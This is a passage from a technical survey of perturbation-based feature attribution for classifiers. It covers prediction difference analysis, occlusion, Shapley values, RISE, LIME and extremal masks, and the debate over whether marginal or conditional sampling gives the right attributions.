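Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to three networks trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, the 16-layer VGG network and AlexNet (the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that Zeiler and Fergus had redesigned). They used windows of 10 pixels inside patches of 14, with 10 samples per window. One image took 20 minutes on AlexNet, 30 on GoogLeNet and 70 on VGG.

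For marginal sampling, they filled each window with pixels from the same position in other photographs. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more closely on the object, while marginal sampling also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Larger windows gave smoother maps, up to the point where the maps became blurred. They were surprised that even single-pixel windows had a measurable effect, although the signs of those scores were hard to interpret.

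Signed scores can show evidence against a class, which a map of absolute gradients cannot. For a photograph of a cockatoo, GoogLeNet's prediction rested mostly on the bird's face, and parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the white body supported the network's second choice, "white wolf". That is plausible, but a map for "cockatoo" can't confirm it; the user would also have to compute the scores for "white wolf".

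They did compare the output layer with the penultimate layer, which holds the logits, by mapping the three highest-scoring classes at both layers for several photographs. For a photograph of an elephant, the top three classes were all types of elephant, and their logit maps looked alike because the same features support all three. The probability maps differed clearly and showed that the network used the ears to distinguish the types. The logit maps therefore help explain why the network classified the image as an elephant at all, while the probability maps help explain why it predicted that type.

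The networks also appeared to use different evidence for the same label. On a photograph of a hot-air balloon, AlexNet relied more on the sky than the other two networks did, and VGG relied heavily on the basket. VGG's second choice was "parachute", so Zintgraf and colleagues presume it had learned to tell balloons from parachutes by the square basket. They could have tested this by measuring the parachute score with the basket removed, but did not.

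Nearly all of this evidence is visual. Zintgraf and colleagues chose most of the photographs to illustrate a range of behaviour, though they call them "quite representative". An appendix adds 34 random ones beside gradient maps. They report no numerical measure of whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the network uses. A network can rely on the background, as the watermark experiment showed, and a correct map should then highlight it, even though a map that concentrates on the object looks more convincing to a person.

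### Brain scans of HIV patients

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. The scans measured fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage and tends to be lower in patients. The classifier was a logistic regression, not a neural network. They trained it on 12 slices of each scan, with 70 people in each group, and it reached 69.3% accuracy in cross-validation, where guessing would give 50%.

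Researchers usually explain such a classifier by plotting its weights, which are the same for every patient, whereas prediction difference analysis gives each patient a separate map. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the voxels (the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels), so replacing a window with a single set of values x̃ lowers the log-odds by the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) over the window. A voxel therefore contributes strongly if it has a large weight and its value differs from the value expected given its neighbours.

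The maps looked less scattered than the plotted weights, and those for four patients showed a distinctly different pattern from those for four healthy people. Neither result is strong evidence of accuracy. The method averages over overlapping windows, here 3 voxels wide, which would make any set of weights look smoother. The analysis took about half an hour per scan, and Zintgraf and colleagues "claim no medical validity" for it. They also say clinical use would need a better classifier.

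The brain scans in the experiment are aligned to a standard position, so a voxel's value depends on its location as well as its neighbours. Conditioning the samples on location too, with the volume divided into a 20 by 20 by 20 grid, made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

### A local Gaussian and ten samples

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, criticise the Gaussian for ignoring the global context and for being a poor model of natural images. The border around each window is only two pixels wide, so if the window covers a dog's eye, the border contains fur and the replacement will be a mixture of fur colours. The eye is predictable from the rest of the face but not from the border, so its score under the Gaussian can be higher than the exact average would give. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that a better generative model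 would further reduce the scores of predictable pixels, and later researchers have used inpainting networks for this purpose.

Using too few samples is a separate source of error. Zintgraf and colleagues used 10 because they saw no significant difference with more. Zhou and Kainz checked one window in one image and found that the estimated probability fluctuated strongly with only a few samples. Both observations can be true, since each pixel's final score averages 100 windows, which cancels out much of the noise.

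Some of it seems to survive, however. On a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave the highest importance to a stretch of wall beside her. A version by Zhou and Kainz that uses the Gaussian's mean in place of random samples did not. When they replaced the exact mean with the average of 10 random samples, the wall was highlighted again. This suggests that the wall's importance came from the sampling and had little to do with the network, although the effect was much weaker in their other examples.

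### Faster versions

The method takes a lot of computation because the network has to run once for every sample in every window. An image 224 pixels wide has 215 × 215 = 46,225 windows, so drawing 10 samples for each requires 462,250 runs, compared with 625 in the earlier occlusion example. Zhou and Kainz estimated that, on their hardware, running the VGG network would take about 172 minutes per image and drawing the samples another five minutes.

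Their version fills each window once, with the conditional mean, and so needs a tenth of the runs. To justify this, they show that averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives roughly the same result as averaging the probabilities. They then argue that the averaging can be done at the input instead of at the logits. This is exact for linear layers and approximately right for ReLU and pooling layers if the samples vary little. The approximation can fail when the samples vary a lot. For example, if a two-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99 on one sample and 0.50 on another, the average probability is 0.75, but averaging the logits first gives 0.91.

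Zhou and Kainz tested the approximation on AlexNet with 200 images, using 500 samples at one fixed location as the reference. The error was close to zero for more than half of the images. The test is lenient because a fixed location often falls on background, where changing the pixels hardly affects the output. With a single replacement per window, the method is a form of occlusion in which the patch matches its surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, likewise treat occlusion and inpainting as single-shot cases of prediction difference analysis.

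Zhou and Kainz also derived a version that needs only one forward and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the difference between the pixel and its conditional mean. In the example with two binary features, the gradient for feature 1 is 1 and the difference at (1, 1) is 1 − 0.9, which gives the same score of 0.1 as conditional sampling. The gradient reflects the first condition for a high score, that the model uses the feature, and the difference reflects the second, that the other features don't predict it. On photographs, however, the maps were too noisy to be very useful.

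Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, object that the original maps show scattered importance within objects and assign some to the background. They divide the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 regions of similar pixels, make a map for each division, and average the five maps. This takes 62 runs of the network, each with one region removed, or about five seconds on GoogLeNet. In one photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog had little effect.

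They take replacement values from the edges of the image, which usually show background, instead of sampling them conditionally on the neighbouring pixels. They also set negative scores to zero. In a test on 100 photographs of single objects against white, their maps matched the object's outline better overall than those of five other methods, including the original prediction difference analysis. The test suits their method because filling a region with values from a white border erases it cleanly. It also measures how well a map finds the object, but the network may rely on something else.

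Gu and Tresp reverse the procedure. They cut out one window, enlarge it to the size of a full image and record how strongly the network assigns it to the class. On VGG this took 43 seconds per image, against 87 minutes for the original method. On 1,000 images, they also covered the highest-scoring point of each map with a 9 by 9 pixel patch and measured the fall in the log-odds. The fall was larger with their maps than with the original method's. Their method requires a network that can recognise an enlarged fragment, and they say it is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

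Gu and Tresp designed their method to deal with a weakness that better sampling cannot remove. They made three copies of a photograph of two zebras, removing one animal's head from the first and a part of its body from each of the others. In all five networks they tested, the probability of "zebra" fell by no more than 0.01 for any copy. The probability scale accounts for part of this, since VGG's fall from 0.9999 to 0.9995 after the loss of the head is about 2.3 bits of evidence before the Laplace correction. But Gu and Tresp also measured the logits, and using them did not solve the problem for some networks, including ResNet. The remaining stripes were enough for the network to recognise a zebra, so removing one part at a time gave every part a score near zero.

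## Redundant and interacting features: removing several at once

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, had already shown the zebra problem with two features. Their example is "1 OR 1", where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. If either input is hidden, the answer is still 1, so each input looks irrelevant, although the two together determine the answer. Their criticism applied to prediction difference analysis, which Kononenko had helped to introduce.

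### OR and AND

For AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, leave-one-out scores err in the opposite direction. The table gives the output of both models for the input (1, 1) when removed features are set to 0.

| Features kept | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, OR equals Shrikumar and colleagues' min(x₁ + x₂, 1), and both leave-one-out scores are again 0. With AND, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the change from removing both features. A classifier that recognised a bicycle only when both wheels were visible would behave like this, and an occlusion map would credit each wheel with the whole prediction.

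More realistic replacement values can't correct the OR scores. While x₂ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever value x₁ takes, so marginal and conditional sampling also give x₁ a score of 0.

### The Shapley value

Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the others, come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with d features, let v(S) be the output when the features in S keep their values and the method replaces the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

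φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The weights have a simple interpretation. Suppose the user starts with every feature removed and restores them one at a time in random order. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S come back before i, so φᵢ is the average change in the output at the moment when i returns.

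With OR, the first feature to return raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. With AND, the second feature to return produces the whole increase, so each again gets 1/2. A feature's leave-one-out score uses only the orders in which that feature returns last, so it is 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

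- The scores add up to the total change in the output.
- Two features that have the same effect in every subset get the same score.
- A feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

For OR and AND, the first two conditions are enough to force the answer of 1/2.

However, the identical scores do not show whether either feature is enough alone (redundancy) or both are needed (dependence). Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation of the Shapley value shows the difference. They give every set of features an interaction term, which is the part of the set's effect that its smaller subsets do not account for. With zero fill, the terms for OR are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. For AND they are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair. The Shapley value divides the pair's term equally between the two features, so each feature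 scores 1 − 1/2 for OR and 0 + 1/2 for AND. To distinguish redundancy from dependence, a user has to look at the pair's term before it is divided.

The Shapley value also depends on the replacement. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all possible values of a missing feature with equal weight. When both inputs are missing, the average output of OR is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide, so each feature gets 1/8 instead of 1/2. For AND, the same calculation gives each feature 3/8. If features are correlated, the result also depends on whether the replacements come from marginal or conditional sampling.

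Computing the value exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, which already require about a million evaluations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the value from a random sample of orders. With a fixed fill, one order takes d + 1 runs of the model and provides one estimate for every feature. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For an image divided into 196 patches, 1,000 orders would take 197,000 runs.

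### Independent features do not make occlusion unbiased

Sarpong and Commey correctly describe occlusion as a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", because it uses only the term in which all the other features are present. But the estimate can be biased even when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, contrary to their claim. Suppose a model computes the OR of two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂. At (1, 1) with zero fill, occlusion gives x₁ a score of 0, while its Shapley value is 1/2. Repeating the calculation does not help, because occlusion with a fixed fill returns 0 every time. For AND, occlusion overestimates the Shapley value by the same amount.

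Their running example also contradicts the claim. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), which is the same as AND, they report a Shapley value of 1/2 for each input, with a baseline of zero, while their occlusion formula gives 1 for each.

This error can occur even when the features are independent, because it comes from an interaction inside the model. Independence makes marginal and conditional sampling equivalent, so removing x₁ means the same thing under both, but it does not determine how much of the output to attribute to x₁. Occlusion is certain to match the Shapley value only if a feature's effect is the same whichever others are present, as in an additive model. Occlusion always keeps the same set of other features, whereas drawing that set at random with the Shapley weights would give an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value.

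### Random masks: RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random combinations. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible. With N masks it is approximately

score(u) = 1/(N·p) · Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) · Mₙ(u)

where Mₙ(u) is the value of mask n at pixel u, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and p is the average value of the masks.

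Switching each pixel on or off independently would create noisy images that can make the output jump, and there would be far too many combinations to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which replaces the sharp edges between cells with gradual transitions.
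3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, so that the cells fall in different places in each mask.

They used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

RISE gives both features of the OR model a score of 1, because keeping either one fixes the output at 1. With AND, keeping x₁ gives an output of 1 only when the mask also keeps x₂, so each feature scores 0.5. But a feature that the model ignores scores the average output over all masks, which is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND. An irrelevant pixel can therefore have a nonzero score on a RISE map, and a score is informative only in comparison with others on the same map. Subtracting the average output over the masks that hide the feature would fix this, giving 0.5 for both features in both models and 0 for the ignored one. With on-or-off masks, this difference is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the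 Shapley value that gives every set of other features equal weight.

*RISE* includes a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

The RISE paper also compared RISE with a sliding square and with LIME, another method based on random masks, by deleting pixels in order of importance and averaging the class probability that remained. A lower average means that the map found the influential pixels sooner. On ResNet50 the averages were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square. However, RISE ran the network 8,000 times per image and LIME 1,000 times, while a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 has 441 positions. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of hiding several regions together from the benefit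 of the extra runs. Even with 8,000 masks, some of the RISE maps had visible background noise.

### Fitting a linear model: LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also removes random groups but summarises the results with a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They grey out random sets of superpixels, run the classifier on each altered copy, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. Copies closer to the original get more weight, according to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. To keep the explanation short, they select K superpixels with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and refit the model on those alone. The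 refitted model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network with 5,000 copies took about ten minutes. The same procedure works on text, with words in place of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

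LIME's coefficients for the two small models depend heavily on the weights. If LIME fits all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ with equal weight, both coefficients are 1/2 for OR and for AND, the same as the Shapley values. If σ is so small that the copy with both features removed has almost no weight, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of 0 for OR and 1 for AND. LIME with a small σ therefore has the same problem as leave-one-out, which removing groups was supposed to solve. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the same kind of regression with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's own weights lack this property.

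A linear model also cannot reproduce OR or AND. The equal-weight fit misses the true output by 0.25 for every combination, even though its coefficients look reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear, and suggest reporting how well the fit matches the sampled outputs. They also note that the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's scores, like occlusion's, depend on the fill colour.

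### Searching for the smallest decisive region

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it with a heavily blurred version, a constant colour or noise. In what they call the deletion game, the search minimises

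λ₁ Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + f(x altered by m)

The first term is the size of the removed region, and the second is the class's remaining probability. The constant λ₁ sets how far the probability must fall to justify removing more area. The reverse problem, called the preservation game, is to find the smallest region that keeps the probability high when the mask blurs everything else.

Together, the deletion and preservation games distinguish OR from AND, which Shapley values do not. With OR, the search has to delete both features to lower the output, but keeping either one preserves it. With AND, deleting either feature lowers the output, and preserving it requires keeping both. The deletion game on AND therefore has two equally good solutions, and a search that returns only x₁ might lead the user to think that x₂ does not matter.

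Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, adjusting every pixel's value a little at each step. This is much more efficient than trying masks at random but requires access to the network's gradients. Neural networks can react strongly to faint, carefully arranged patterns that rarely occur in real photographs, and a search that is free to set every pixel will find such patterns. In one example, the mask contained fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, a mask meant to remove a pole instead added sharp artefacts to the sky. Both masks lowered the network's score without showing which part of the scene the network had used.

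They added three safeguards. The search works on a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarges it, so fine patterns are impossible. It shifts the image by a few random pixels at each step, so the mask cannot depend on exact alignment. And the objective gains a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values:

λ₂ Σᵤ |∇m(u)|^β

Here ∇m(u) is the difference between the mask at u and at the adjacent pixels, and β is 3. The search takes 300 steps and uses the blur replacement, which is less prone to artefacts than noise or a constant colour because it doesn't create sharp contrasts.

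To check the results, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The shapes lowered the class's probability quickly with all three replacements, although the search had used only blur. A mask that relied on a delicate pattern would probably have failed this test. Surprisingly, in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars.

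The constants λ₁ and λ₂ remain a weakness. They trade off probability, area and smoothness, which have no common unit, so different settings give different masks and there is no way to tell which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. They choose an area, such as 10% of the image, and look for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest class score when the rest is blurred. They repeat this for six areas between 5% and 80% and report the smallest area whose mask restores the score of the intact image.

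A statement such as "10% of this image is enough, and 5% is not" is easier to interpret than a mask that depends on λ₁. It is reliable only if the search found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The method also needs far more computation, with 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 for all six. In one photograph of a porcupine, 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole. But in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the preserved region grew towards the reported size.

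### Which design choices matter

Researchers usually compare whole methods, which makes it hard to tell why one does better. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the methods' components into more than 300 versions. They tested these versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50), which took almost a billion runs.

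Every version divided the image into about 49 segments and faded the removed ones towards the average colour, with smooth edges. To grade a map, Pihlgren and Främling covered the image in ten stages, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The grade is the class's average probability in the first case minus its average in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better. The table shows the range of grades across formulas for turning outputs into scores.

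| Segments removed in each run | Runs per image | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One | up to 50 | 13.3 |
| All but one | up to 50 | 14.9 |
| Random half | 50 | 6.8 to 16.0 |
| Random half | 400 | 22.3 to 24.1 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 24.0 to 25.8 |
| Very few or nearly all first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 to 18.8 |

Removing a random half of the segments at a time worked much better than removing one segment at a time, but most of the improvement required more runs. With 50 runs and a simple average, the grade rose only from 13.3 to 16.0. Extra runs helped less when they used extreme masks. With 49 segments, each of 8,000 such masks removes or keeps at most three. If several parts of an object are each enough to produce the label, as with the zebra, removing three of them may change very little.

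The formula mattered less than the sampling, except with 50 random masks. In that case the linear fits of LIME and KernelSHAP scored 6.8 and the simple averages scored 16.0, probably because the regression had to estimate 49 coefficients and an intercept from only 50 observations. The study's version of prediction difference analysis used the flat fill rather than conditional sampling, so the results don't show whether realistic replacements help.

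Replacing square cells with superpixels also raised the average grade, by 2.2 to 2.9 points for the four formulas that Pihlgren and Främling tested with every kind of sampling. They also tried giving each pixel a blend of the scores of nearby segments, weighted by how strongly each segment's mask had faded that pixel. This added 1.4 to 2.1 points with square cells but only 0.5 to 0.8 with superpixels, less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of the four formulas. Two ways of smoothing the edges gave nearly the same results. Every version used smooth edges, so the experiment shows that smooth masks are useful for spreading scores over pixels, but not whether networks react less strangely to them than to hard-edged masks.

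The grade favours certain methods because it is computed by covering pixels with a flat colour, much as those methods do. It also does not measure whether an explanation is useful to a person. The networks are all convolutional, too. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks. Most of these were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and typically let distant patches exchange information directly. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, so a user with a transformer should repeat the comparison on it before relying on the rankings.

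## Does importance describe the model or the data?

When a method removes several features at once, conditional sampling can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Marginal sampling avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which problem is worse.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Take again the model f = x₁, with two binary features that are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs that go into the Shapley value are:

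| Features kept | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where the method keeps feature 2 and has to draw a value for feature 1.

Under conditional sampling, feature 1 adds 0.5 to the output if it is restored first and 0.1 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Feature 2 adds 0.4 if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored second, so its value is 0.2, although the model does not use it. Marginal sampling gives Shapley values of 0.5 and 0. At the input (1, 0), the conditional values are 0.7 and −0.2, so feature 2 appears to lower an output that it cannot affect.

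Feature 2 gets all its credit from the case where feature 1 is also missing. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) gives a general formula showing that a leave-one-out score never includes that case, so feature 2 scores exactly 0 under either kind of sampling. This objection to conditional sampling therefore doesn't apply to prediction difference analysis, although averaging over windows can still give some credit to a pixel the model ignores.

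Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard credit for unused features as a serious fault. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which had coefficients of zero. Conditional Shapley values still gave those seven nonzero scores. They warn that if a fairness rule forbids a model from using a feature, an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model breaks the rule.

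This is consistent with Shapley's proof, which guarantees a score of 0 to a feature that never changes the averages in the table, rather than the model's output. In the conditional column, restoring feature 2 alone raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, so by Shapley's conditions it has contributed.

### Setting an input is an intervention

Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP, their family of Shapley methods, by the conditional average and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was right all along, and that later attempts to get closer to the conditional average were a step backwards. Their argument has four steps:

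1. An explanation should describe how the output depends on the model's inputs. The inputs cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world.
2. An input is distinct from the real feature it records. Someone can type a different age into a loan model without making the applicant any older.
3. Keeping a feature at its value therefore means setting an input, which is an intervention. Observing that feature 2 is 1 makes it likely that feature 1 is 1 as well. Setting the input for feature 2 to 1 breaks the link and reveals nothing about feature 1.
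4. The remaining inputs should then vary as they normally do, including any correlations among themselves. This is marginal sampling, with all the missing values copied from the same row of the data.

In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for interventions, the conclusion is

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where S is the set of features kept, R is the rest, and "do" marks values that someone has set. The conditional average, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], describes values that someone has merely observed.

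Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of sampling on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and marginal sampling came closer to this. The result can't settle the dispute, because in a linear model that quantity is the marginal Shapley value. The experiments show that conditional sampling gives a different result, which advocates of conditional sampling do not deny.

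### Inputs that cannot occur

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reject the first step. They hold that an explanation should cover the model's behaviour only on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Marginal sampling can produce inputs outside it, such as a 12-year-old with a driving licence. Training did not constrain the model's output for such a person, so the output is arbitrary, but it still enters the average.

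Suppose the two binary features always agree. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give the same output for every input that can occur. Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0 for f, but 0 and 0.5 for g. The difference comes entirely from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature in both models. I think the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether f and g should have different explanations.

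Frye and colleagues tested a realistic version of this case on US census records. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The altered network agreed with the original on over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

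Both results are correct. The altered network had stopped responding to the sex column, but its predictions favoured men or women much as before, because other columns carry the same information. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a hiring model that uses zip code but not ethnicity. Conditional scores reveal the leak from ethnicity, which marginal scores miss, but neither kind shows that the leak runs through zip code. A developer would need to know this to close it. Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor would thus read a nonzero score as a false alarm, while this developer would read the same score as a useful warning.

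In another experiment, Frye and colleagues built data with a known explanation. Each normal example had 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden value. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. The marginal method mixes values from different examples, which created new outliers, so the detector flagged an outlier even when the five odd features were missing.

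Conditional scores also closely reflect the data. Frye and colleagues used ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs, to train a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. This supports using conditional values to find informative features, but also supports the complaint that they reveal little about the particular model.

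### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of sampling depends on what the user wants to know, whereas both sides had assumed that one kind must be right in general. They give an application for each kind.

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in each order, and measured the fall in the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave some credit to features whose values hardly affected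 the model.

The test was almost certain to favour marginal sampling, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The test also treats each feature as if an applicant could change it separately, although the data include age, which applicants can't change.

The other application is a search for genes that affect how a leukaemia responds to a drug. Here the model is only a tool, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it selects the wrong one, marginal Shapley values assign no importance to the gene that affects the response, while conditional values assign it some. Ranking genes by their conditional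 values recovered more of the 40 at every position in the list.

However, Chen and colleagues also found a result that weakens the case for conditional sampling even when the aim is to learn about the data. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal Shapley values did about as well as conditional values had done with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to train a more suitable model than to change the explanation. Chen and colleagues consider marginal values the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

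All their experiments used linear models. One, which predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, also shows that conditional scores depend on which features the explanation includes. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features' importance fell.

### Correlation treated as causation

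Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the compromise and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". Rozenfeld objects to averaging over the orders in which features return. In the 90% example, if feature 1 returns first, the scores are 0.5 and 0, which Rozenfeld shows are the right causal attributions if feature 1 influences feature 2 in the world. If feature 2 returns first, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, which are right if feature 2 influences feature 1. The conditional Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.2 average these scores, so they combine two contradictory causal assumptions. If a third factor drives both features, neither assumption is true.

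Rozenfeld accepts that marginal sampling produces impossible inputs, but considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better methods can at least partly fix. In Rozenfeld's view, the conditional approach is conceptually mistaken, and no amount of data would fix that.

The derivation is sound, but the conclusion also depends on the premise that every explanation is a causal claim. Rozenfeld states this premise openly, but it does not hold for Chen and colleagues' gene search. A researcher who reads the 0.2 as a measure of what feature 2 reveals about the output is not claiming that feature 2 causes anything. Frye and colleagues could also object to calling the other problem practical. More data will never include 12-year-olds with driving licences, so there is no correct output for the model to learn for them.

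In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with Janzing and colleagues that explanations should be causal, but reject their second step, the separation of inputs from real features. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and the season influences the temperature. Marginal Shapley values give identical explanations for an autumn day and a winter day at 13 °C, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues would credit the season for its indirect effect through temperature. Conditional sampling does this too, but it would also credit temperature in a model that predicts hotel bookings from the season, even though changing the temperature does not change the season. Distinguishing the two cases requires causal knowledge that neither the model nor the data can supply on their own.

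### A compromise and its cost

Two of Janzing's co-authors later took the problem of impossible inputs more seriously. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) still treat keeping a feature as an intervention, but they average only over inputs in a chosen region where data are common.

One test used a model that relied on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.85. Conditional Shapley values ranked the unused feature higher for more than 30% of inputs, the restricted version for 4%, and marginal values for none. The model was then changed to use the previously unused feature outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Marginal values now ranked that feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and the restricted version for about 10%.

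The scores depend on which combinations of features the region includes. In the 90% example, each of the two combinations in which the features disagree has a probability of 5%. If the region includes them, the restricted scores equal the marginal scores, 0.5 and 0. If it excludes them, each feature gets 0.25, so the unused feature gets more credit than it does under conditional sampling. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy.

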